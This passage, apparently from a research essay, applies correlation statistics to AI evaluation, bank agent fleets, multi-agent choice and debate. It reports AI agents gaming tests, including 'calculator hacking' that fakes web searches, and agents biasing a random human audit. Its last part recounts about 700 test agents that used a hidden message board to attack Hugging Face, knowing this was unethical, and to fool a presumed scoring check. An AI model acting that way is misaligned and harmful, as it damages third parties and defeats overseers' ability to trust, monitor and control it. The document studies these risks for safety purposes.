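where σ² limits how widely θ can vary and is at least as large as its variance. With σ² = 0, this is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for independent items. The term 1/(4n) vanishes as n grows, but σ² remains.

Lin and colleagues applied an extended version of this bound to six small open models on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. If the questions were independent, the scores would have 95% margins of error of 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points. Allowing for differences between subjects widened these margins to between 3.3 and 5.3 points. More questions on the same 57 subjects would narrow them only slightly. The wider margins depend on a fitted model of how accuracy varies between subjects, and they are relevant to predicting how the language models would do on other subjects of the same kind.

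Predicting the full MMLU score from a random subset of the questions is easier. A high or low θ moves the subset's average and the full average together, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. For n questions out of N, the probability that the two averages differ by t or more is at most

2 exp( −2t²nN / (N−n) ).

A random 5,000 questions therefore give the full score to within 1.54 points with 95% confidence, at about a third of the cost.

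The same cancellation works for a deployment, without a prior, if the test runs are exchangeable with the deployed ones. But the bound is much too loose for rare failures. After 3,000 clean tests, it allows a failure share of up to 2.5% in a million further runs, or about 25,000 failures, while the rule of three allows 1,000. An error of 0.03 percentage points is trivial in an exam score, but it amounts to about 300 failures in a million runs.

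To make tests resemble deployment, Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They call this deployment simulation. GPT-5.2 classified the simulated runs as evaluations about as rarely as it did real conversations. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the simulation predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. For the kinds that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time, while those prompts were right 54% of the time.

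The forecasts of actual rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they were no better on average than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic with its browser tool while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. Anyone who had treated the prediction as a known rate would have expected 17 cases in a million conversations, give or take 4, and would have seen about 350.

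Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, including how tools behaved. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. For coding agents, they had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, its imitations passed for real in 11.6% of comparisons. Giving the model access to the original conversation, the code, past tool responses and read-only network services raised this to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the imitations were indistinguishable from real responses.

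Accuracy also depends on whose conversations are used. When Williams and colleagues replaced recent conversations with public ones from 2023 and 2024, the typical error grew from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, perhaps partly because OpenAI changed the system prompt. So even deployed runs may not be exchangeable with each other if they are months apart.

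A developer can avoid most of these differences by first releasing the model to randomly chosen users and checking what happens. Suppose 3,000 clean tests are followed by ten failures in the first 30,000 real runs. The expected number of failures in the next million runs is still 333, but the standard deviation falls from 333 to about 102. A limited release only makes sense for failures that are tolerable one at a time, and it is unlikely to reveal very rare ones. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance of seeing it in a sample of a million is about 10%.

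## Financial agents built on one foundation model

A bank that uses thousands of AI agents to handle payments, loan decisions or trades has to budget for their mistakes. One agent pays the wrong supplier, another misreads a contract, and each mistake seems small and specific to the agent that made it. If so, the average loss per agent across a large fleet should barely change from month to month, and the bank can treat it as a running cost, like card fraud.

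Banks have tried the same argument on loans, where its weakness is well understood.

### Loans that depend on one economy

If borrowers defaulted independently, a bank with 100,000 loans would know almost exactly what share of them would default each year. But a recession hurts many borrowers at once. Oldrich Vasicek worked out the effect on a large portfolio in a 1987 memo, and his *Limiting Loan Loss Probability Distribution* (1991) describes the resulting distribution of losses.

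In his model, a borrower defaults if the value of its assets falls too low. That value depends partly on the state of the economy, Y, which all borrowers share, and partly on the borrower's own luck. Both have normal distributions. If p is the average default probability and r is the correlation between two borrowers' asset values, the default probability in an economy of state Y is

p(Y) = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) − √r × Y) / √(1−r) ),

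where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Given Y, borrowers default independently, so p(Y) is the θ of de Finetti's theorem, the random limit that the share of defaults approaches as the portfolio grows. Aksu's simulations of voting copies use a model of the same form.

The table applies the formula to an endless supply of loans that each default with probability 5% in a given year.

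| Correlation between asset values (r) | Share defaulting in a median year | Share exceeded one year in 1,000 | Chance that more than 20% default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 4.6% | 16% | 0.01% |
| 0.10 | 4.1% | 24% | 0.4% |
| 0.20 | 3.3% | 38% | 2.3% |
| 0.30 | 2.5% | 52% | 4.3% |

A higher asset correlation makes the median year better and the worst years much worse, so a lender who looks only at ordinary years will think the riskier portfolio is safer. Defaults are much less correlated than asset values. At an asset correlation of r = 0.10, the intraclass correlation ρ between two defaults is only about 0.026, but this still caps the effective number of loans at about 39.

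In *Loan portfolio value*, Vasicek (2002) starts by asking how much capital a lender needs to support its loans. International bank rules still use a formula from this family of models, and they base capital requirements on the loss a bank should exceed only once in 1,000 years.

### What the 2008 crisis showed

Before 2008, banks bundled mortgages into pools and sold each pool in slices. In an example from the American operations research society INFORMS (2009), the investor in the safest slice loses nothing until more than 20 mortgages in the pool have defaulted. The industry priced such slices with the Gaussian copula, which is closely related to Vasicek's model. The table's last column shows how sensitive these prices were to r. For a huge pool whose safest slice starts to lose money when 20% of borrowers default, raising r from 0.05 to 0.20 makes a loss on that slice about 200 times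 as likely.

After the crash, a magazine article called the Gaussian copula "The Formula That Killed Wall Street", a headline MacKenzie and Spears quote at the start of their history of these models. Their companion article covers a little-known episode in 2005 that traders called "the correlation crisis", which suggests that the trouble was visible two years before the larger crisis began.

The crisis was consistent with Vasicek's limit. Because the limit is random, adding mortgages to a pool can't remove the risk of a nationwide fall in house prices. The crisis showed how badly people can estimate the correlation when their data contain no such fall. It also exposed a weakness in the normal distribution. In the model, the most extreme losses of two borrowers are almost independent unless r is 1, but in a real crisis they tend to occur together. Donnelly and Embrechts (2010) discuss the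 Gaussian copula's drawbacks in *The Devil Is in the Tails*, their reply to critics who blamed mathematics for the crisis.

For AI agents, the counterpart of a recession could be a faulty model update or a form of attack that works on every copy.

### A fault that hits the whole fleet

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply this reasoning to fleets of agents that run on one foundation model, a general-purpose model on which companies build products. Sriram Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Seung Jung Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but they write on their own behalf and call the monograph preliminary.

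They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst share α of outcomes. With α = 2.5%, for example, it is the average loss across the worst one in forty outcomes. Value at risk, a more familiar measure, is the smallest loss in that share, so it doesn't reflect how large the other losses in the share are.

In their model, the loss of agent k is

L_k = a_k C S + e_k.

S is 1 if the shared fault occurs, which has probability π, and 0 otherwise. C is the cost of the fault to a typical agent, and a_k is how strongly it affects agent k, with an average of 1 across a large fleet. The ordinary loss e_k is independent for each agent, has finite variance and averages m. Nagaraj and Lee prove that if π is no larger than α, the expected shortfall of the average loss per agent approaches

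πC/α + m

as the fleet grows. The expected loss is only πC + m.

If ordinary losses average 1 per agent and the shared fault has a 1% probability of costing each agent another 100, the expected loss per agent is 2. The expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of outcomes, approaches 41 per agent as the fleet grows.

The proof begins by averaging the losses over the fleet. By the law of large numbers, the ordinary losses average out to 1. The shared fault doesn't average out, because S is the same for every agent. The average loss per agent therefore approaches a random limit, which is 101 with probability 1% and 1 with probability 99%. The worst 2.5% of outcomes consist of the 1% in which the fault occurs and another 1.5% in which it doesn't, so their average is

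(0.01 × 101 + 0.015 × 1) / 0.025 = 41.

The expected shortfall of a finite fleet approaches that of the limit as the fleet grows. If two quantities differ by ε on average, their expected shortfalls differ by at most ε/α, which is 40ε here. With 10,000 agents whose ordinary losses have a standard deviation of 1, the average ordinary loss is typically within 0.01 of its expected value, so the fleet's expected shortfall is within about 0.4 of 41.

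The next table shows the effect of sharing a model. In the middle column, each agent's fault occurs independently, with the same 1% probability and the same cost of 100. For simplicity, the ordinary loss is always 1.

| Agents | Expected shortfall per agent, separate faults | Expected shortfall per agent, one shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 41 |
| 10 | 12.8 | 41 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 41 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 41 |
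| 100,000 | 2.1 | 41 |
| no limit | 2 | 41 |

A single agent looks the same in both columns, so a bank can't learn which column describes its fleet by testing one agent at a time. Value at risk at the same 2.5% level would also mislead the bank. It is 1 for the fleet with the shared fault, because it is the smallest loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, and the fault occurs in fewer cases than that.

### Lowering the loss from a shared fault

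Hiring more agents doesn't help, and neither does dividing them into teams if all the teams run on the same model. Nagaraj and Lee consider irreversible actions, such as payments that nobody can recall, and find two ways to reduce the loss. A bank can reduce the share g of the fleet that the fault affects, or it can prevent some share c of the harmful actions that the fault would cause. In the example, their formula for the expected shortfall becomes

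1 + 40 g (1−c).

Either halving the exposed share or preventing half of the harmful actions lowers the expected shortfall from 41 to 21. To prevent harmful actions in a financial fleet, Nagaraj and Lee suggest sending large irrevocable transfers through a separate route that no agent controls.

Nagaraj and Lee also conclude that detecting harmful actions doesn't lower the loss, but this follows from their assumption that detection comes only after the money has gone. If a reviewer can hold a payment for an hour and cancel it, review is a form of prevention. They accept this elsewhere in the monograph, where they say the claim depends on how a particular system works.

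Using several foundation models reduces the exposure, but adding only a second may not lower the expected shortfall. If each model has its own independent 1% fault, the middle column of the table applies, with models in place of agents. Ten models would lower the expected shortfall to 12.8. Two models would leave it at 41, because a fault would hit half as many agents but occur about twice as often, and the worst 2.5% of outcomes would still include every fault. Halving g lowers the shortfall more because the other half of the fleet is then assumed to have no shared fault of its own. A second model would still help a bank that fears losing everything at once, since it cuts the chance of the whole fleet failing together from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

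Even these figures are optimistic, because the errors of models from different developers had a correlation of 0.39 in Kohli's panel of judges, and an attack written for one model may work on another.

### Agents that respond to each other

So far, an agent's loss hasn't depended on what the other agents do. Trading agents, however, may sell because others are selling. Nagaraj and Lee represent this by adding a share λ of the other agents' average loss to each agent's own:

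L_k = a_k C S + λ × (average loss of the other agents) + e_k,

with λ between 0 and 1. If the others lose 10 more on average and λ is 0.5, this agent loses 5 more.

Averaging this equation over the fleet gives a simple result. Each agent's loss appears in the "other agents" average of everyone but itself, so the average of all those averages is the fleet average again. Call it L̄. With a_k averaging 1, and ē for the average ordinary loss, the equation becomes L̄ = CS + λL̄ + ē, and therefore

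L̄ = (CS + ē) / (1−λ).

An initial loss of 1 causes a further loss of λ, which causes another of λ², and so on, for a total of 1/(1−λ). With λ = 0.5, every figure in the example doubles, so the expected loss is 4 and the expected shortfall is 82. With λ = 0.9, they are 20 and 410.

This multiplier increases the risk from a shared fault, but in a very large fleet it adds no risk by itself. If the fault can't occur and λ is constant, the average loss settles at m/(1−λ), which is higher than it would be without the multiplier but perfectly predictable.

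That changes if λ rises under stress. Suppose every agent runs on a different model, with no shared fault, but the agents watch each other more closely when markets are under stress. λ is 0.1 in calm periods and 0.6 in the 1% of periods with stress. With ordinary losses averaging 1, the average loss per agent approaches 1/0.9 = 1.11 in calm periods and 1/0.4 = 2.5 in stressed ones. The limit is random again, although the agents share no model. The expected loss is 1.125 and the expected shortfall is 1.67. If λ reaches 0.9 under stress, the expected shortfall rises to 4.7.

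Nagaraj and Lee describe this as common risk that comes from the agents' interaction alone. That is somewhat overstated, because the agents share the state of the market, and all of them change their behaviour when it changes. De Finetti's theorem gives a reason to look for such a shared cause. The result also needs ordinary losses to have a positive average. If the agents' ordinary gains and losses cancel out, m is zero, and a large fleet's average loss approaches zero in both states.

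Whether λ rises under stress is unknown. Nagaraj and Lee cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models followed the crowd less than finance professionals did, but nobody has repeated it under stress.

### Splitting a fleet into groups

A bank can limit the risk from rising responsiveness by dividing its agents into groups that respond only to their own members. If each group also faces its own source of stress, the groups' losses rise at different times, and the average over many groups becomes predictable. Nagaraj and Lee prove that adding a group never raises the expected shortfall, and that the expected shortfall falls toward the expected loss as the number of groups grows. In their simulation, sixteen groups removed about 80% of the gap between expected shortfall and expected loss, and sixty-four removed about 90%.

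Keeping stress independent across agents is the difficult part, because sixteen trading desks with separate software will still all notice a crash in the same market, and λ will rise in all of them together. An operator may do better to stop λ from rising, for instance by fixing, in all market conditions, how much weight an agent can give to other agents' trades.

The two risks therefore need different remedies. Using different models reduces the loss from a shared fault, but agents can still copy each other in a panic. Separating agents into groups slows the copying, but if all the groups run on one model, a faulty update will reach them on the same day.

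Groups also help against a compromise that spreads from one agent to the next, for example through a stolen password. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of a large random network, if each compromised agent would infect two others on average, an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 80% of the fleet. Splitting the fleet into four isolated groups limits an outbreak that starts in one group to about 20% of the fleet. An attacker who can start outbreaks in all four groups can still reach about 80%. The isolation also has to cover messages between groups, because a compromised agent can ask an agent in another group to make the payment.

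### Missing numbers

None of these results shows how large the risk is for an actual bank. Nagaraj and Lee chose their parameters for illustration and say so repeatedly. The close match between their simulations and their formulas only confirms the algebra, because the simulations draw random numbers from the same equations.

The probability of a shared fault matters most and is the hardest to estimate. If it is 0.1% instead of 1%, the expected shortfall in the example falls from 41 to 5. If it is 2.5%, the expected shortfall is 101. Suppose a bank has run its fleet for 100 months without a shared fault. By the rule of three, the monthly probability could still be as high as about 3%, so the record is compatible with all three probabilities. A larger fleet wouldn't have helped, because each month provides only one observation of whether a shared fault occurs, even with a million agents.

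The all-or-nothing shock is another simplification. A real fault might affect only agents that handle a certain currency, or usually cost little but occasionally a great deal. Such differences can matter even if the expected loss stays the same. A shared fault with a probability of 10% and a cost of 10 has the same expected loss as the one in the example, but an expected shortfall of only 11. A fault with a probability of 0.1% and a cost of 1,000 has the same expected loss and the same expected shortfall, 41, as the one in the example, but it could ruin a bank that would survive a loss of 100 per agent. A bank should therefore look at the size of the worst losses as well as their average.

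Loss records alone also can't show whether the cause was a hidden shared fault, a compromise that spread between agents or agents copying each other, because each can produce the same pattern of simultaneous losses. Nagaraj and Lee suggest varying which agents can communicate, or how strongly they respond to each other, and comparing the results.

### How concentrated is the use of models in finance?

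Surveys give a rough idea of how many firms depend on the same suppliers. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the three largest suppliers made up 44% of the model providers that firms reported. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority collected responses from 196 firms for the 2026 edition. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), the top three providers of access to models now account for 54% of reported relationships, and the top three cloud providers for 79%.

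The increase may partly reflect changes in the survey. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed after 2024, and that most of the detailed findings come from only 105 firms.

The Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 76% of the financial firms it surveyed worldwide used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. These shares add up to more than 100%, so many firms use more than one provider. Whether that protects them depends on how they divide the work. A firm that uses one provider for all its payments and another for all its customer emails has no second model to fall back on for payments. The survey also found that 48% of financial regulators used OpenAI's models, so a regulator's tools could have the same blind spots as those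 of the firms it supervises.

None of these figures is the exposed share g in Nagaraj and Lee's formula, because a count of relationships gives a trial project the same weight as a system that moves billions, and one provider may sell several models with different faults. If 30% of the agents in the earlier example ran on the faulty model and the rest had no shared fault, the expected shortfall would be 13 instead of 41. To make that calculation for a real financial system, a regulator would need to know which model and version is used for each important task.

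For now, most agents can do only limited damage on their own. Lewis Silkin reports that 80% of the surveyed firms had deployed agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% allowed or planned to allow agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. Most agents make recommendations that a person carries out, which provides some protection if that person would notice a bad recommendation.

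The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, lists common technologies and providers among the ways AI is tying financial firms more closely together. Milliken and Seers, covering the report for Reuters in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, mention recent failures of Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason not to rely on one provider. A faulty update can be worse than an outage. An outage is obvious because the agents stop working, but after a faulty update they keep working and make the same mistake everywhere.

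Nagaraj and Lee point to a simple precaution against faulty updates, which is to give a new version to a small part of the fleet first. This keeps g low while the bank watches for problems. But a bank can do this only if it controls when its agents change version. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members reported that firms may have little control over their suppliers' changes, which often come at short notice.

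## Agents that share inputs or influence one another

Agents can go wrong together even without a faulty update if they work from the same inputs or copy each other. People who still expect a large group to behave well usually argue that individual deviations will cancel out, or that a well-behaved majority will restrain the rest.

These arguments need opposite conditions. Deviations cancel only if agents deviate independently and in both directions, but a majority can restrain the others only if agents influence each other, which means they aren't independent. Some deviations also go in only one direction, so they don't cancel even when agents are independent. If each of 1,200 agents has an independent 1% chance of breaking into someone else's server, about twelve will do it, and the others' good behaviour won't undo the damage.

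### A random choice without communication

*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, October 2026) reports a test of whether separate agents' choices even out. Groups of four agents had to decide, without communicating, which of them would participate in a task. The group's loss was (f − q)², where f is the share of the group that participated and q is the target share, here one third.

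The agents were not told to choose randomly, but the prompt gave them no way to agree on roles. If each agent participates independently with probability 1/3, the expected loss is 1/18, or 0.056, compared with 0.111 if nobody participates.

In most versions, the prompt also included an identifier, a number written as 32 digits in base 16. Nobody told the models to use it, but with reasoning switched on, every model tested made choices that depended on it. GPT-6 Sol, from OpenAI, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google, mostly participated if the identifier was in the lowest third of the possible values. An agent following this rule would participate if its identifier began with "38", which is about 22% of the way up the range, and stay out if it began with "b4", which is about 70% of the way up.

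With a rule like this, the sampling seed rarely changes the choice. When Ezaki and colleagues sent the same prompt twice, GPT-6 Sol made the same choice 92% of the time and Gemini 88%, compared with about 50% for independent draws. The prompt nearly determines the choice, much as it does at temperature zero.

Ezaki and colleagues then ran 64 groups in each of several conditions. In one, each agent had its own random identifier. In another, all four agents in a group shared the same identifier. In a third, the agents had different identifiers in a common time-ordered format, in which the first digits record when the software created the identifier.

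To see what went wrong in each condition, they split the loss into three parts. If every agent participates with probability p and any two choices have correlation ρ, the expected loss for a group of four is

(p−q)² + p(1−p)/4 + 3ρp(1−p)/4.

The first term is the squared bias, which is zero if the agents participate at the target rate. The second is the variance that independent agents would have, and the third is the covariance between agents. The last two add up to the variance of an average of four correlated outcomes.

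| Model and identifiers | Participation | Loss | Squared bias | Independent variance | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, private | 36% | 0.041 | under 0.001 | 0.057 | −0.016 |
| GPT-6 Sol, shared | 36% | 0.211 | under 0.001 | 0.057 | 0.153 |
| GPT-6 Sol, time-ordered | 95% | 0.385 | 0.375 | 0.013 | −0.002 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, private | 30% | 0.047 | under 0.001 | 0.052 | −0.006 |
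| Gemini 3.8 Flash, shared | 32% | 0.192 | under 0.001 | 0.054 | 0.138 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, time-ordered | 93% | 0.368 | 0.351 | 0.017 | 0.000 |

With private identifiers, the agents did about as well as independent random choice. (The negative covariances are probably chance, since the agents had unrelated identifiers and couldn't see each other.)

When the four agents shared an identifier, they all applied the same rule to the same number. They still participated about a third of the time on average, but 91% of GPT-6 Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's were unanimous, compared with about 20% for independent agents. Covariance made up over 70% of the loss. This covariance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.90 between two copies of GPT-6 Sol and 0.85 between two copies of Gemini, so a group of four was equivalent to about 1.1 independent agents. If GPT-6 Sol kept to the same rule, adding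 more agents with the same identifier would reduce its loss from 0.211 to no lower than about 0.205.

Time-ordered identifiers caused a different failure. In 2026 their first digits placed them about 1/157 of the way through the range, far below one third, so nearly every agent participated. Squared bias made up 97.2% of GPT-6 Sol's loss and 95.4% of Gemini's. GPT-6 Sol's groups were unanimous 78% of the time, but agents that each participate 95% of the time will usually agree even if they choose independently.

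A developer can find the bias by testing one agent with time-ordered identifiers, because the agent will participate far too often. Testing agents one at a time with fresh random identifiers cannot reveal the covariance, because each agent participates at the right rate whether or not others share its identifier.

Ezaki and colleagues added the three-way split after seeing the data. A shared identifier affected a third model, GPT-6 Luna, much less, with 33% of its groups unanimous. Some predictions also failed. Ezaki and colleagues expected nearly all agents to participate when their identifiers were the numbers 1 to 4, but GPT-6 Sol's agent 3 participated in every group and its agent 2 in only 2% of them. The agents were no longer exchangeable, because the numbers had become something like roles.

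### Making agents choose independently

Telling the agents to participate with probability 1/3, "at random and independently of the other agents", helped only partly. With a shared identifier, 61% of GPT-6 Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous. Giving each agent its own random number worked much better. In all 768 answers from the three models, the agent participated if and only if its number was below 1/3.

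Mixing models from different developers may not help, though nobody tested mixed groups. Given the same identifier, GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models made the same choice 91% to 95% of the time. Independent choices would match 53% of the time.

Some models seem to take their own copies into account. Without an identifier, Gemini never participated, and summaries of its reasoning often included the point that identical agents with identical prompts would choose alike. If copies can't choose differently, not participating is the right choice, because the loss is 0.111 when nobody participates and 0.444 when everyone does.

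The same habit can undermine a random audit. Ezaki and colleagues asked models to send a random 1% or so of customer requests to a human reviewer. GPT-6 Sol selected 17 of 1,008 new requests, which seems close enough to 1%, but all 17 were among the 18 requests with identifiers in the lowest 1% of the range. A customer who knew this and could choose an identifier could avoid review. When each request came with a random number, all four models tested followed it in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases. An operator who needs random choices should therefore generate the numbers in ordinary software.

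### Pólya's urn

In these experiments, an investigator could trace the correlation to the prompt. Agents that see each other's choices can become just as correlated without a common input. The standard example is an urn named after the mathematician George Pólya.

Start with one red ball and one blue ball. Draw a ball at random, put it back and add another of the same colour. The probability of red, red, blue is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and the probability of blue, red, red is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. Reordering the draws only rearranges the numerators, so the draws are exchangeable. Any particular record of n draws with s reds has probability

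s!(n−s)! / (n+1)! = ∫ θ^s (1−θ)^(n−s) dθ,

where s! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to s. The right-hand side is de Finetti's formula with a uniform distribution for θ. The share of red balls therefore converges to a random limit that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, although nobody put a common cause into the urn.

You can't tell from outcomes alone whether agents imitate each other or share a disposition. Suppose two companies each run 1,000 agents that decide one after another whether to take a forbidden shortcut. At company A, training has given every agent the same unknown probability θ of taking it, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. At company B, each agent copies a decision chosen at random from a pool containing all earlier decisions plus one imaginary yes and one imaginary no. Any given sequence of decisions is as likely at company A as at company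 B. At either company, there is about a 10% chance that more than 90% of the agents take the shortcut.

An experiment can distinguish the two companies. If company B isolates its agents, each has only the imaginary yes and no to copy, so about half take the shortcut every time. Isolating the agents at company A changes nothing, and the share who take the shortcut can still be anything from 0 to 100%. The companies could also order their first ten agents to take the shortcut. This wouldn't affect the other agents at company A, but at company B it would raise the expected share of the other agents who take the shortcut from 50% to 92%.

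Imitation can shift a group less when the agents' own inclinations are stronger. With one ball of each colour at the start, the final share of red has a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. It falls to 11 points with ten of each and to 3.5 points with a hundred of each.

Ezaki and colleagues cite *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, as evidence that language models can also acquire collective biases by interacting. The urn shows why tests of single agents could miss such a bias. It starts out balanced, and the early draws decide which colour ends up in the majority.

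### Debate and peer pressure

Developers sometimes deliberately let agents influence each other. In multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models this with a process that closely resembles Pólya's urn. Each agent keeps a count for every possible answer and gives each answer with probability proportional to that answer's count. After each round, the agent adds the answers it has seen to its counts.

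Suppose five agents each start with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of answering correctly. On average, three of the five answers in the first round are right. When an agent adds these answers to its counts, the expected counts become 6 and 4, which is still 60%. Choi and colleagues prove that this holds in general. An agent's belief in the right answer may rise or fall in a particular debate, but its expected value stays the same, which makes the belief a martingale.

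Debate makes the agents more alike, which reduces the benefit of voting. In this example, the five agents are unanimous 9% of the time before the debate, and their majority vote is right 68.3% of the time. After one round, they are unanimous more often (12%), but the vote is right less often (66.7%).

Choi and colleagues compared debate with simple voting on seven benchmarks, using five copies of a small model.

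| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The martingale result assumes that agents only count answers, which real agents don't always do. On arithmetic problems, the accuracy of five Qwen agents that could all see each other's answers fell from 76% after two rounds to 67% after three, while a single agent scored 81%. The Llama agents went from 82% to 83%. An agent that can recognise a correct argument should do better than one that only counts answers, and Choi and colleagues improved debate by giving correct answers more influence.

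In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) studied agents under pressure from a unanimous majority. An agent first completed a factual statement correctly, for example by naming Madrid as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Between 8% and 90% of agents gave in, depending on the model. A single peer rarely changed an agent's answer.

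Many of the agents that gave in still showed signs of their original reasoning. Ni and Zou searched the models' internal activity for the unspoken link in that reasoning, which in this example is Spain. In Qwen3.5-4B, it was among the 100 most prominent words 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated link. The difference was 22 to 24 points in two other models and only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. Ni and Zou don't call this a belief, but it suggests that a group's stated consensus can exaggerate how far its members agree.

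These results somewhat support the idea that a majority can restrain the rest, since one bad agent among several good ones would probably persuade few of them. But a bad majority can sway a good minority in the same way. A small detail can also change how easily agents give in. When Ni and Zou hid an agent's earlier answer from it, the share of Qwen3.5-4B agents that gave in rose from 8% to 89%.

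### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can find and exploit software flaws. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from each other. But they all installed software through the same internal service, and one agent found a way to leave messages there that others could read.

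Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it. METR reports that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned tasks. They joined because they thought it would help the group find a way to cheat on the test, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. The agents developed signals such as "STOP" and "VETO", but used them to avoid getting in each other's way.

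The agents had much in common before they exchanged any messages. Most had the same weights, and OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that it had trained the research model for persistence and for working with other agents. Many also had the same kind of problem, because some ExploitGym tasks are accidentally impossible. After reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, the agents also shared the false belief that a scorer would check how they had reached their answers. Hundreds of them spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

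But the agents also influenced each other. METR found that one agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. After one agent posted a finding about Hugging Face and another confirmed it, hundreds dropped what they were doing and joined in. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and the group achieved things that METR thinks no single agent could have. Such a group can do much more harm than its members would do in total if each acted alone.

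It is hard to say how much each of these contributed. Agents had set up a different board about five hours before the main one, and others had left each other notes during training in May, which suggests a disposition that doesn't depend on one chance discovery. OpenAI says it trained the research model while the earlier board existed. If that training rewarded agents for using the board, behavior that one set of agents copied from each other became part of the weights that all later copies share.

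GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for about 10% of the transcripts that METR received from agents on the main board, but only about 5% of the attackers. This suggests that its agents were less likely to join the attack than those running the research model, although the figures are rough and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The best test would be to run isolated copies of the research model on the same tasks, but METR couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated the model after the incident. METR's analysis also covers only agents that reached the board, so it doesn't show what the others did alone. Because there was far too much material for people to read, METR relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to review it. METR found that these reviewers often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing, and it couldn't rule out that they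 had misled it.

### What a participation rate of 58% can predict

If 700 of 1,200 agents joined the attack, the participation rate was 58%. Treating the agents as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which seems precise enough to predict the rate in the next incident.

The rate depends on which agents one counts. It was over 90% among agents that had already been on the board for four hours, and at most a few percent among all the agents OpenAI launched. Anyone forecasting the rate in a future incident would first have to predict how many agents will find a way to communicate.

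The margin of error is a bigger problem because it assumes that the agents decided independently, but they all read the same board and nearly all ran on the same model. The table shows how much the participation rate would vary from one incident to another for several assumed values of ρ, with 1,200 agents and an average rate of 58%.

| Correlation between two agents (ρ) | Effective number of agents | Standard deviation between incidents |
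|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 1.4 points |
| 0.01 | 92 | 5.1 points |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 16 points |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 35 points |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 47 points |

Nobody knows which row applies, because a single incident, like a single month in a bank's loss records, can't show how much the rate varies. If ρ is high, data from 1,200 interacting agents amount to little more than one observation of whatever the agents have in common.

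Whether the agents imitated each other or shared a disposition matters for prediction too. If the 58% came mainly from the research model's disposition, another group of its copies in the same situation would probably behave similarly. If it came mainly from imitation, even an exact repeat could end very differently, because the result would depend on what a few agents happened to post early. In either case, the 58% may be of little use for predicting what would happen with a different model, different tasks or no message board.

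Dividing a fleet into isolated groups, as Nagaraj and Lee suggest for banks, limits imitation only if the agents can't bypass the divisions. OpenAI says it already intended to keep agents apart in most training and evaluation.

To predict how groups will behave, a developer has to test many separate groups and treat each as one observation. Ezaki and colleagues did this by resampling whole groups of four instead of single agents when they calculated margins of error for their split of the loss. With 1,200 agents, a developer could run 30 isolated groups of 40. If ρ within each group were 0.5, the average participation rate would have a margin of error of about 13 points, instead of the 3 points expected if all the agents were independent. The 30 results would also show how much groups differ. But all 30 groups would run on the same weights, so the results would apply only to that model.
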